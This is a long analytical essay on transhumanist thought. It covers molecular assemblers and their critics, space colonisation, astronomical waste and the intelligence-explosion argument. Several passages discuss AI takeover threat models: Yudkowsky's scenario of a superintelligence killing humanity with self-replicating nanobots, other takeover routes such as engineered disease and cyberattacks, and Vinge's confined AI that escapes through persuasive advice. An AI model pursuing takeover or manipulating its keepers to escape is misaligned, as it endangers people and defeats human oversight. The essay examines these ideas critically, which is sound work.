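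To guard against accidents, he proposed assemblers that lacked some ability needed to copy themselves in the wild, and sealed laboratories where people could run experiments and take out information but no hardware. A laboratory would destroy its contents if anyone broke the seal. In the next chapter he added "active shields", a permanent automated defence that would work like an immune system and attack dangerous replicators wherever they appeared. These shields would create another problem, because whoever controlled machines that were everywhere and could destroy other machines would hold great power. The shields would also have to keep up with weapons designed by automated engineers, so the defenders would need automated engineers too.

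The danger of an accident now seems much smaller, partly because of Drexler's own later work. A desktop factory that needs electricity and purified chemicals cannot escape and feed on a forest. *Grey goo is unlikely*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a shortage of iron often stops algae and bacteria from growing, so a replicator made largely of rare elements would also have trouble multiplying outdoors. Neither point does much to reduce the danger of deliberate misuse, since a factory that can make its own weight of laptops in a few hours could presumably make weapons just as fast.

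### Sticky fingers

Chemists objected to the assembler soon after it became well known. Garfinkel wrote in 1990 that lone atoms are so reactive that a robot arm could easily pick one up but might not have enough energy to release it. Groups of atoms would be easier to release, but the arm would have to hold them with a chemical bond or a molecular cage. He doubted that one arm could bond to any fragment its designer chose, because proteins that carry fragments usually fit only one or two kinds. Robert Silby, another MIT chemist, added that molecules vibrate and bend, so they would not behave like small versions of ordinary machine parts. Drexler had tried to answer this objection in 1981, arguing that in typical structures the vibrations are a modest fraction of the distance between atoms.

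Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, gave these doubts their best-known form in 2001. He argued that controlling a reaction would mean controlling every nearby atom, so an assembler would need many "fingers", which would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler replied in an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003. He wrote that his assemblers had no such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes carry out precise chemistry without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which rules out most of the materials Drexler wanted to build with, and asked what chemistry would do the same job without water. Drexler said that an assembler's arm would mechanically guide reactive molecules through a vacuum.

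Drexler was right to reject Smalley's objection about fingers, since he had never proposed that an assembler should control each atom separately, and the ribosome shows that molecular machines can build to instructions. Smalley's second point was better. The ribosome makes soft chains in water, so it gives little support to the idea of machines that build stiff solids in a vacuum. Drexler had calculations for such machines but no experiment. In 2006 he claimed that Smalley had refuted "only absurd ideas from the popular press", which overstates his case, because Smalley's second point applied to what Drexler had actually proposed.

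At the US government's request, a National Research Council committee reviewed the national nanotechnology programme. Its report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), covers Drexler's proposal in a few pages. The committee found that his arguments "make use of accepted scientific knowledge" but that nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. It compared them with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket. The committee noted that a calculation could show that a structure would be stable once it existed, but not how to make it. It concluded that the speed, error rate and efficiency of the proposed systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time" and recommended funding experiments.

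Drexler welcomed this as the informed judgment he had waited twenty years for, and the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* called it quite good compared with earlier reports from Washington. But the committee would not predict the numbers that determine whether a nanofactory would work at all, and a sceptic could accept its entire assessment.

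One group, the Nanofactory Collaboration, did try the experiments. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), by a pseudonymous computational physicist, gives the fullest account. The group hoped to place carbon on diamond, then build complex structures, then run many tools in parallel, all by 2023, and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Its theorists simulated a tool that would carry two carbon atoms to a diamond surface and leave them there. The atoms bonded readily to the surface, but when the tool withdrew, pulling them off again took less energy than leaving them behind. The germanium version failed in four of five simulated attempts and the silicon version in all of them. These results supported Garfinkel's objection, even though they came from people who wanted the method to work. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, which titotal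 found surprising.

The laboratory work stopped at an earlier stage. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham and an open sceptic, joined the project with the only experimental team. Starting in 2008, the team spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurred images. When the microscope's tip became blunt, they had to move it to a metal sample for repair and then bring it back. Without a clear image, nobody could tell whether an atom had landed in the right place. The team switched to silicon, where they used the tip to flip a tiny mechanical switch. Research on diamond largely ended in the early 2010s. In 2023 Moriarty told titotal that nobody had yet used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

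The collaboration's failure counts against the predicted dates. In 1995 Drexler had suggested about 2015 as a rough figure, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010. The failure doesn't show that assemblers are impossible, because one group was working with one difficult material and had much less money than it wanted.

As of October 2026, nobody has built an assembler. Atomically precise work has gone furthest on silicon surfaces, with a method that the National Research Council had already described. Researchers cover the silicon with a single layer of hydrogen, remove chosen hydrogen atoms with a probe, and let phosphorus atoms settle in the gaps. Physicists in Australia have made working quantum devices this way. The method is slow, and it patterns a surface rather than building moving parts.

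Designing proteins, the first step Drexler proposed in 1981, has gone much better, thanks largely to AI. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker, for designing new proteins by computer, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2025 Baker and his colleagues reported proteins, designed with AI, that protected mice from lethal snake toxins. Designing a useful protein no longer takes years of trial and error. But proteins are soft and mostly work in water, so the step from proteins to stiff machinery, which Smalley questioned in 2003, has yet to be made. Titotal doubts that protein machines would help with it, because he cannot see how they would stop two tool tips from sticking to each other, a problem that appeared in the Nanofactory Collaboration's own simulations.

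### From software to physical power

People who worry about superintelligence have to explain how a computer program could overpower humanity, and Yudkowsky used nanotechnology to do so. In his account, a superintelligence would work out molecular designs, persuade or pay people to make the first molecules in ordinary laboratories, and from then on have machines that could copy themselves without human help. It would not need an army or a visible industry, and people might have no warning. His scenario ends with "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic robots that spread through the air on solar power and kill everyone at the same moment. He argued that a superintelligence could do at least this much and would probably find something better.

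Doubling makes the last stage fast, and a mind that thinks a million times faster than ours would make the design stage fast. Titotal argues that the laboratory work between them would be the bottleneck, because faster thinking does not speed up experiments. A program that learns the board game Go can play a huge number of games in a minute, but a chemist has to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last experiment failed. Accurate quantum simulations cannot replace the tests, because they can take weeks on a supercomputer and still rely on approximations. An AI that used human laboratories would work at a human pace, and to avoid them it would first need an automated laboratory, which people would have to build. Titotal guessed that, at the research pace of 2023, nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they ever came.

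Advocates had expected experiments to be quick. The Foresight Institute pointed out that a single chemical step can take seconds or less, so researchers with molecular manipulators could try new ideas much faster than spacecraft designers can. That may well be true once the manipulators work, but Moriarty spent his ten months trying to see the surface, before there was anything to manipulate.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied to titotal that the human record was the wrong evidence. He considered instead a million superintelligences with a few years and a whole country's workers to do physical work for them. He thought they would do far more research than humanity has, and could build an automated laboratory within a few years at most, perhaps in less than one. He also thought it a mistake to concentrate on diamond, and gave about a 50 per cent chance to some very powerful nanofactory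 but only 5 per cent to a diamond one. Titotal agreed that some self-replicating machine more impressive than a bacterium was very likely possible, but doubted that the superintelligences would cooperate or that a whole nation could work on the plan in secret. Both said their numbers were guesses.

Their disagreement is about how many more experiments it would take to build a working machine, which nobody knows. Kokotajlo is right that a million tireless researchers would change the pace. But his scenario already gives the AIs an obedient country, and with it most of the power that nanotechnology was supposed to provide, whereas Yudkowsky's story was frightening because its AI began with almost nothing.

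Kokotajlo's second reply gives more support to the general worry about AI. He wrote that if nanotechnology took ten years or longer, a superintelligence would probably have better ways of taking over. It might use engineered diseases, cyberattacks, or ordinary factories and weapons, and an argument for AI risk needs only one method that works. In the LessWrong discussion of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal accepted that the post had examined only one proposed method and did not refute AI risk as a whole.

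Most of the alternatives to fast nanotechnology need equipment, supplies or human helpers for longer, and people could notice and respond. Someone who no longer assumes fast nanotechnology can still believe that a hostile superintelligence would win, but has less reason to think that it would win secretly, all at once and soon after being switched on.

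## Why does space colonisation enter the argument?

Space colonisation entered transhumanist thinking about superintelligence for two reasons. First, other planets and stars hold almost all the matter and energy that an expanding machine civilisation could use. Second, they could support so many people that some transhumanists began to judge present decisions about technology mainly by their effect on the distant future. Both reasons assume that machines could spread through space with little help from Earth.

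### From one colony to a galaxy

Many transhumanists were space enthusiasts first. In the 1970s the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed building large rotating habitats in orbit from material mined on the Moon. Keith and Carolyn Henson founded the L5 Society in 1975 to promote his plan and named it after a point in the Moon's orbit where a habitat could stay in place with little fuel. Drexler worked on space settlement with O'Neill as a student, before he turned to nanotechnology.

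O'Neill wanted to house people near Earth. In his 1998 introduction to transhumanism, Bostrom argued that once a single self-sustaining colony could send out its own probes, colonisation could continue without help from Earth. It could spread across the millions of stars in our galaxy, he wrote, and then to millions of other galaxies. The first colony would have to survive without supplies from Earth and also build and launch whatever founded the next one, and no space station can do either.

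Colonisation by self-copying probes would work by doubling, like the copying of assemblers, but much more slowly. In 1980 Robert Freitas published a design for a probe with a 500-ton replicator that would take 500 years to make a copy, mainly because it would gather fuel slowly. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, and 38 doublings would produce a probe for each of them. The copying would take 19,000 years, less time than light needs to cross the galaxy, so most of the delay would come from travel. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, cite an earlier estimate that fairly slow ships could colonise the galaxy's disc in 50 million to a billion years. Even the longer time is only about a tenth of the galaxy's age of roughly 10 billion years.

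Bostrom overstated how far space colonisation could go. He wrote of "filling the observable universe with our descendants", but the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, and most of the distant galaxies are already out of reach. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimate that probes travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach about 4 billion of the 170 billion bright galaxies in the observable universe, or 2.4 per cent.

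### Why send machines?

A ship with human couples, life support and a factory would count as a self-copying probe, since its crew could have children and build another ship. Armstrong and Sandberg thought it a poor design because it would weigh thousands of tons, could not accelerate hard, and would have the social problems of a small group shut in together for generations. They preferred a replicator of 30 grams, including its AI and arms, which would land on an asteroid, unfold solar collectors and start building larger machines. They chose this weight by looking at nature, where an acorn weighing as little as a gram can grow into a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. Assemblers would be far lighter, but Armstrong and Sandberg used them only as a lower limit because nobody knows how to build one.

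People might still travel as data. If a machine stored information in diamond, using two kinds of carbon atom as ones and zeros, a gram could hold about 60 million uploaded minds at 100 terabytes each. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), Moravec estimated that a brain could fit in 10¹⁵ bits, but that the simulated body and surroundings it would also need might take a thousand times as much. An AI could do without the simulated body that keeps a human mind sane, so it would need less storage than an uploaded human.

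In 1998, Bostrom saw cost as the main obstacle to space colonisation, which cheap manufacture by molecular machines was supposed to remove. AI would replace the crew and the workers who would otherwise mine, build and repair everything. Since the machines would copy themselves, people would only have to pay for the first few.

Armstrong and Sandberg based their plan on similar assumptions. They supposed that people will eventually be able to replicate anything nature does, including self-copying and intelligence, and that any task that can be done can be automated. They allowed a few thousand years for both. Transhumanists who expected superintelligence hoped for the same abilities within decades, because they thought machines would do the inventing.

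### Six hours of sunlight

*Eternity in six hours* shows that launching the probes might take little energy. Armstrong and Sandberg would use a fixed launcher, such as a long line of electromagnets, so that each probe would carry fuel only for stopping. The launchers would draw power from a Dyson swarm, a huge number of mirrors and collectors orbiting the Sun.

The material for the swarm would come from Mercury. Automated mines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use a tenth of the power to throw rock into space, where factories would turn half of it into new collectors over five years. Those collectors would send power back to the mines. On these figures, one square kilometre of collectors would produce roughly 670 more square kilometres in each five-year cycle, so about six cycles would surround the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that the mines would use up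 the whole planet in 31 years, removing most of its mass in the last four.

They assumed that the swarm would turn a third of the Sun's output into useful power and that the launchers would waste half of that. The table gives the results for four kinds of probe.

| How the probe stops | Speed, as a share of light speed | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
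| Nuclear fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| No rocket; the expansion of the universe slows it | 99% | 1 kilogram | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

Each fusion probe would carry about 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy, and sending two to every reachable galaxy would take 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. The swarm would supply that in 21,600 seconds, the six hours of the paper's title. The last row suits only the most distant targets, where the expansion of space would remove most of a probe's speed by the time it arrived.

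Armstrong and Sandberg say that their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust are the weakest part of the design. Both enter the calculation as exponents, so small errors have large effects. A probe with a fission rocket would have to weigh about a million times as much as the replicator it carries to slow down from half the speed of light to a stop. If the rocket's exhaust were 10 per cent slower, the probe would have to be more than four times as heavy. Dust would be a bigger problem for the fastest probes, because at 99 per cent of light speed a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would destroy one. Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate of the dust between galaxies implies that about 31 probes would have to set out for one to reach the greatest distance, which they rounded up to 40. If there were ten times as much dust, the same formula would require about 700 trillion probes.

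The weight of the replicator matters less. If it weighed 500 tons, as in Freitas's design, the fusion launches would need 11,400 years of the swarm's power, which is still a short time compared with the journey. The plan would still work if much of the engineering fell short of expectations, as long as machines could run a mine on Mercury and copy themselves without human help.

### Computers the size of planets

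Transhumanists often imagined that the machines would build computers from the matter they found. In *Meme trace*, a message to the Extropians' mailing list, Sandberg (1999) thought the idea began with Keith Henson of the L5 Society, who had talked of converting Jupiter's mass into computers to run copies of himself. The list's members came to call any planet-sized computer a "Jupiter brain".

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, asked what the known laws of physics would allow. A solid ball of diamond much more than 9,000 kilometres in radius would collapse under its own weight, which sets a rough size limit for the simplest design. His example, Zeus, is just under the limit and weighs 1.8 times as much as the Earth. Its processors form an outer layer about a kilometre thick, and the interior is almost entirely wiring. Light takes 0.03 seconds to travel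 from the centre to the surface, long enough for each processor to switch 30 billion times. A mind that large would have to work as many separate parts that exchanged messages slowly.

Sandberg credited Zeus with up to 10⁴⁹ operations a second, but his dimensions don't support that figure. A layer of the volume he gave would hold about 5 × 10²⁸ processors of the size he specified, a billionth of the number he stated. He also thought each processor might be a cluster of up to a trillion smaller ones, so the corrected total could be lower or higher than his. Either way, it would far exceed any estimate for a human brain.

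Heat is the harder limit, because erasing a bit of information always releases some energy. Zeus could get rid of only 10 billion watts at the temperature Sandberg wanted, 4 degrees above absolute zero, so it would have to do nearly all its work by reversible computing, which avoids erasing anything. His second example, Uranos, is a swarm of separate machines around a star. Signals between distant parts would take eleven minutes on average, but by his figures Uranos could erase more than ten trillion times as many bits a second as Zeus.

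In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Robert Bradbury (1999) favoured a swarm of computers over a single planet-sized one, or "Jupiter brain". He objected that a Jupiter brain could not use all of a star's power without melting, and that it would waste much of its energy pumping coolant through itself. He proposed a "Matrioshka brain", named after the Russian nesting dolls, with many shells of computers around a star. The innermost shell would run on starlight and pass its waste heat outwards to power the next, slower shell, and so on. He accepted that a Jupiter brain might still be quicker at some problems, since its parts would be closer together.

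### The cost of waiting

Bradbury's work on these machines later supplied one of the main numbers in an argument about ethics. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to work out how many lives humanity forgoes for each century that it delays colonising the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He used three estimates:

- The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
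- The resources of each star could power 10⁴² operations a second, a figure he took from a manuscript by Bradbury that assumed nanotechnology.
- Simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, the upper figure from his own 1998 estimate.

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ people alive at once. If each lives for a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. Bostrom put the loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second, but a century has 3.2 billion seconds, so the figure is nearer 3 × 10²⁸. With Moravec's estimate for the brain, these population and loss figures would be a thousand times larger.

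Bostrom also made an estimate without simulated minds. If each star could support ten billion biological people, the supercluster would hold 10²³ of them, and more than ten trillion lives would be lost for every second of delay. He wrote that the exact numbers did not matter because they were all huge.

The larger estimate assumes that every technology on the transhumanist list works, but it depends far less on nanotechnology than on simulating minds and capturing the output of whole stars. To get 10⁴² operations a second from a star like the Sun, a computer would have to perform about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule of energy. Today's AI chips manage a few trillion simple operations per joule. If computers never became more efficient than that, the total would fall roughly a thousandfold, to 10³⁵ lives a century.

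So far this looks like an argument for haste, since someone who brought colonisation forward by one second would create more lives than any charity could save. Bostrom concluded the opposite. A delay loses only the lives that people would have lived during it, while extinction loses all of them. Suppose a colonised future would last *T* years, with about the same number of good lives in each, and that humanity has a probability *P* of reaching it. Raising that probability by a small amount *Δ* is then worth a delay of

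*d* = (*Δ*/*P*) × *T*.

Galaxies last for billions of years, so suppose that a surviving civilisation would last one billion years and that its chance of survival is close to 100%. Raising that chance by one percentage point would then justify delaying colonisation by about 10 million years. The justified delay is longer if the chance of survival is lower or the future is longer, and Bostrom's figure is "over 10 million years". Any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Bostrom therefore concluded that utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, should put reducing existential risk ahead of colonising space sooner.

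The number of lives does not appear in the formula, so the case for safety over speed would hold even if nobody ever left the Earth. If humanity stayed on one planet for another million years, it should still accept a delay of at least 10,000 years for one percentage point of safety. The enormous population matters when comparing existential risk with causes such as poverty or disease, because it makes every other cause look tiny. In both cases, delay is justified only if it makes people safer. If waiting a century exposed them to more danger from war or disease than it removed from AI, Bostrom's argument would count against waiting.

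Bostrom used "astronomical waste", the phrase in his paper's title, for the loss from delaying space colonisation, which he treated as a smaller concern than failing to colonise at all. *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, notes that many later writers usually mean the loss from failed colonisation instead.

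### Do the missing people count?

Nobody in Bostrom's 10³⁸ exists yet, and many people doubt that not being created harms anyone. A person-affecting view counts only people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, so it excludes these lives. Bostrom calculated that, on this view, extinction in 2003 would have taken an average of perhaps 40 years from each of six billion people. He considered that a disaster of roughly the same order as world poverty or disease, so reducing existential risk would be one very important cause among several.

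He then argued that some people alive now might live to enjoy the colonised future, if superintelligence or nanotechnology stopped ageing in time. He thought technological forecasts were so unreliable that nobody should put the chance below about 1 per cent. That unreliability is a good reason to avoid extreme confidence, but it does not show that 1 per cent is a better estimate than 0.1 per cent. His argument also depended on the reward being enormous. He conceded that Bill Gates did not seem much happier than people with far less money, but thought that very long lives and greater mental powers might keep adding to a person's well-being in a way that money does not.

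If he is right about that, a person-affecting utilitarian has a strong reason to hurry, because people who die of old age while the world waits for safer technology also lose everything. Safety then no longer automatically takes priority over speed. Whether to wait depends on how much risk each year of waiting removes, a question that Bostrom modelled in 2026.

Even someone who counts possible people must assume that their lives would be good. Bostrom called this a weak assumption, since any civilisation able to colonise the supercluster would probably be able to give its members lives worth living. But it would also have to want to, and a civilisation that relied on forced labour, or created minds without caring how they felt, could be just as large.

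### Would it work, and would anyone still want it?

*Eternity in six hours* does not prove that colonisation is feasible. Armstrong and Sandberg admit that it is much easier to show that a design fits known physics than to say when, how or whether anyone could build it. The gap is wider here than it was between Drexler's calculations and a working assembler, because no machine has ever run unattended for even a thousand years.

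*Eternity in Six Hours* argues that an advanced civilisation could easily travel between galaxies. Its main purpose is to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens if intelligent life is at all common. It calculates that a civilisation that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from any of 2.6 million galaxies. With a start five billion years ago and 99 per cent of light speed, the number rises to 388 million. The absence of any sign of aliens is therefore evidence against the paper's claim that the journey is easy. If the claim is right, either almost no civilisation has ever been able to make the journey, or something reliably stops those that could, or the visitors have not revealed themselves.

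Armstrong and Sandberg reply that any technical barrier would have to stop every species, however inventive, and that a lack of interest would have to be just as universal. Within a single civilisation, some groups might want to spread life or escape their rulers, and the rulers might send "police probes" ahead to stop them. These are good reasons to doubt that everyone stays at home by choice. But intelligent life may still be extremely rare, which would leave humanity free to expand, or civilisations may tend to destroy themselves before they spread, which would make Bostrom's concern with existential risk more urgent.

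His defenders can also accept that colonisation is unlikely. A one-in-a-million chance of 10³⁸ lives still gives an average of 10³² lives. But if tiny chances of vast rewards could outweigh everything else, anyone could win an argument by promising a large enough reward, and many people reject the rule for that reason. The comparison between safety and speed is easier to defend because it does not depend on the vast numbers.

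Another objection is that colonists might stop caring about what made the future worth having. The economist Robin Hanson argued that the colonies that spread fastest would produce most of the later colonies, so over many generations the frontier would fill with cultures that used up resources quickly and valued little except expansion. Armstrong and Sandberg answer that the probes they describe would go straight to their targets, so any distant colony would be at most about two launches away from the original culture. That leaves little room for this kind of selection.

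The reply deals with selection between colonies, but a colony could still change a great deal during a billion years in one place. To prevent that, its founders would have to fix the machines' values in advance and make those values very hard to alter. The future would then depend on whoever chose the values. If an AI with goals nobody wanted launched the probes, the same precautions would preserve its goals as the probes spread to every galaxy within reach.

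### Who decides before the launch?

This problem has drawn people who study AI towards space law. A guest on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, observed that all humans still live on or just above one planet, but that their descendants will eventually be too scattered to coordinate. Anything that should hold for all of them may have to be settled before they leave.

The existing rules offer little help. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but governments disagree about whether companies may own what they extract there. In *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) call the treaty "deeply aspirational". The treaty gives peaceful scientific exploration the same standing as other uses of space and requires each party to show "due regard" for the others. Barentine and Venkatesan worry mainly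 about military activity in orbit, which does not depend on superintelligence or star-sized computers.

Commercial plans have also brought AI and space closer together. SpaceX has combined with xAI, the company behind the Grok models, and Elon Musk, who founded both, has argued for running AI data centres in orbit, where sunlight is almost constant. Cooling limits these plans as it did Sandberg's and Bradbury's, because a machine in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. A one-gigawatt data centre at room temperature would need more than a square kilometre of radiator, emitting heat from both sides, as well as its solar panels. In a June 2026 piece listed on the *Space exploration* page of the think tank Brookings, Lauren Tokos describes the "feasibility gap" of orbital data centres as a governance risk.

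80,000 Hours' *Space governance* argues that simply delaying risky activity in space would probably not work, because it might need more international agreement than governments can reach. Companies see a growing market, and states fear that a rival will dominate space. The profile suggests deciding in advance how to allocate property, settle disputes and restrict weapons.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has linked such rules to superintelligence. Its 2025 essay *How to make the future better* suggests agreements that would take effect only if an intelligence explosion began, or once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. They might cover launches into orbit, resources elsewhere in the solar system, or resources beyond it. The essay connects the renewed interest in space governance with how SpaceX has cut launch costs. Forethought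 (2025) also published a post on whether space debris could block access to outer space, which would stop colonisation at its earliest stage.

Conditional rules are attractive because governments can accept them now without giving up anything they currently do. But they would take effect when they were hardest to keep, because a country or company that led an intelligence explosion might soon be able to reach the resources first, and would then have the most to gain by ignoring the rules it had signed. Someone would also have to decide whether the explosion had begun.

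## What is the argument for an intelligence explosion, and does it hold?

Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 was wrong, but his argument about what such a machine would do has lasted. The argument gives good reason to think that machines could keep improving machines. It doesn't establish that the improvements would stay large or come quickly, and most of the serious disagreement since has been about their size and speed.

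### Good's conditions

Good opened his 1965 paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." His argument for an explosion then takes five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
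4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on, until human intelligence was far behind.
5. People would therefore never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps are hard to dispute, since they only apply a definition. Step 4 needs a machine that can improve on itself as well as on human work. If people designed the machine, it can do this, because it can design better machines than people can. The same reasoning applies to each successor, but it doesn't establish how large each improvement is or how long it takes. It also assumes that the machines will use their ability.

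Good (1962) suggested that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He wanted there to eventually be only one such "oracle", controlled by the United Nations, because several machines might come into conflict.

Good also answered an economic objection from the British scientist Vivian Bowden, who saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person when it is much easier to produce human brains by having children. Good agreed that stopping at human-level intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought that the machine could be made ultraintelligent for about double the cost.

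The condition about docility affects only whether people would benefit from the explosion, not whether it would happen. In his 2005 history, Bostrom ends the quotation just before this condition, with the claim that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". According to Gizmodo, writers almost always leave out both the condition and the paper's opening sentence. Bostrom had ranked superintelligence among the worst existential risks in 2002, so he can hardly have meant to hide the danger, but the shorter quotation makes a conditional promise look unconditional.

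Good had been blunter about the danger in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), where he wrote that the explosion might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. His later condition, that the machine tell people how to control it, is weaker and rather odd. A machine that does this honestly is already obedient in the way that matters most, so the condition assumes much of what people would need the machine's help to achieve.

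### Vinge's prisoner

Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes Good's condition in full but objects that Good did not pursue the most disturbing consequences. Vinge thought such a machine would not be a tool of humans, any more than people are tools of rabbits.

He also gave a reason to expect the change to be fast. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, which tests every change in the real world. People can simulate the results of an action in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from other animals. Each new intelligence might then create the next "on a still-shorter time scale", and developments once expected to take a million years might come in the next century. He thought writers of realistic science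 fiction had noticed the problem first, because they found "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to work out what would happen.

Drexler had proposed keeping superhuman machines safe by confining them physically or building rules into them. Vinge rejected both methods. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. For every day outside, the prisoner would have about 2,700 years to think of "helpful advice" that would also lead to escape. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition would favour the rivals.

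A confined machine that could do 2,700 years of thinking in a day would still get only one day's worth of information from outside, so the extra time is less of an advantage than it sounds. Its keepers would be fairly safe if they ignored all its advice. But nobody would build such a machine in order to ignore it, and Vinge's argument applies to anyone who acts on its advice.

Vinge also wrote that if the explosion never came, progress in hardware would level off because there would be no machines to take over the design work. People would have very powerful computers that nobody could improve further, and the period would probably look like a golden age.

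### The premise that carries the weight

Philosophers largely ignored all this until David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, laid the argument out so that a sceptic would have to say which step fails. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argued:

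1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. All three premises assume that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. Possible obstacles include a disaster, a shortage of resources, and a decision by people or machines to go no further.

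For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. He added that if blind evolution produced human intelligence, deliberate engineering should produce it much faster. The argument from evolution is flawed because, as Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out, intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced them, even if this required such luck that it has almost never happened anywhere else. Chalmers accepted in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that the argument from evolution should be secondary to the one from emulation.

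Whether the second premise holds depends on how people build the first AI. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because a more exact copy of a brain is not more intelligent than the original. Chalmers expected methods such as machine learning to be easier to extend, since researchers can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer.

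The argument depends mostly on the third premise. If every machine can build one that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the 49th generation will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original. If instead the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the machines will never be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the original. In both cases every machine builds a better one, as Good said, but only the first case leads to superintelligence.

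To rule out the second series, Chalmers had to assume that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He called this the proportionality thesis and described it as the argument's "most crucial assumption". His main evidence was a comparison between the mathematician Alan Turing and an average person. He wrote that the difference in their design abilities was relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing of importance.

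This example is thin support. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that it is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it cannot show what would happen after many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example doesn't connect intelligence with design ability in the way Chalmers needs.

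The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised the problem of shrinking gains in 2012. Chalmers replied that his argument already stipulated a minimum gain for each generation. That answers the objection to the argument's logic, but leaves open whether real machines would keep achieving the minimum. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators in a symposium of 26 articles focused on the proportionality thesis.

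Chalmers showed that the argument can survive with weaker assumptions. The thesis need only hold for one kind of machine, and for enough generations to reach superintelligence. The argument also doesn't need a general measure of intelligence. It works with any ability if having more of it makes a system proportionately better at creating systems with that ability, and programming may be an example. However, an explosion in programming ability might not bring equal gains in science, persuasion or wisdom. Chalmers thought enough abilities would rise together to make the result interesting, but he called the extent of the connection an open question.

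### How returns change the growth

A simple equation shows why so much depends on the size of the gains:

d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*ᵖ

Here *I* is the intelligence of the machines, *t* is time in years and *c* sets the initial pace. The exponent *p* describes the returns, meaning how much faster machines make further progress as they become more intelligent. If *p* is 0, their intelligence makes no difference and *I* rises by the same amount every year. If *p* is 1, *I* grows by a constant percentage, like money at compound interest. If *p* is above 1, the percentage keeps rising.

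The table starts with *I* = 1 and *c* = 0.5 a year, and assumes that machines do all the research.

| Time | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 years | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 years | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 4 years | 4 | 7.39 | Infinite |
| Time to reach 1,000 | 122 years | 14 years | 3 years 10 months |

When *p* is 1.5, the solution is *I* = 1/(1 − 0.25*t*)². The denominator reaches zero at four years, so *I* grows without limit as *t* approaches four years. After one year, the fastest of the three cases is only 14 per cent ahead of the slowest, and nobody can measure machine intelligence that precisely, so people living through the early part of an explosion might not know which kind of growth they were in.

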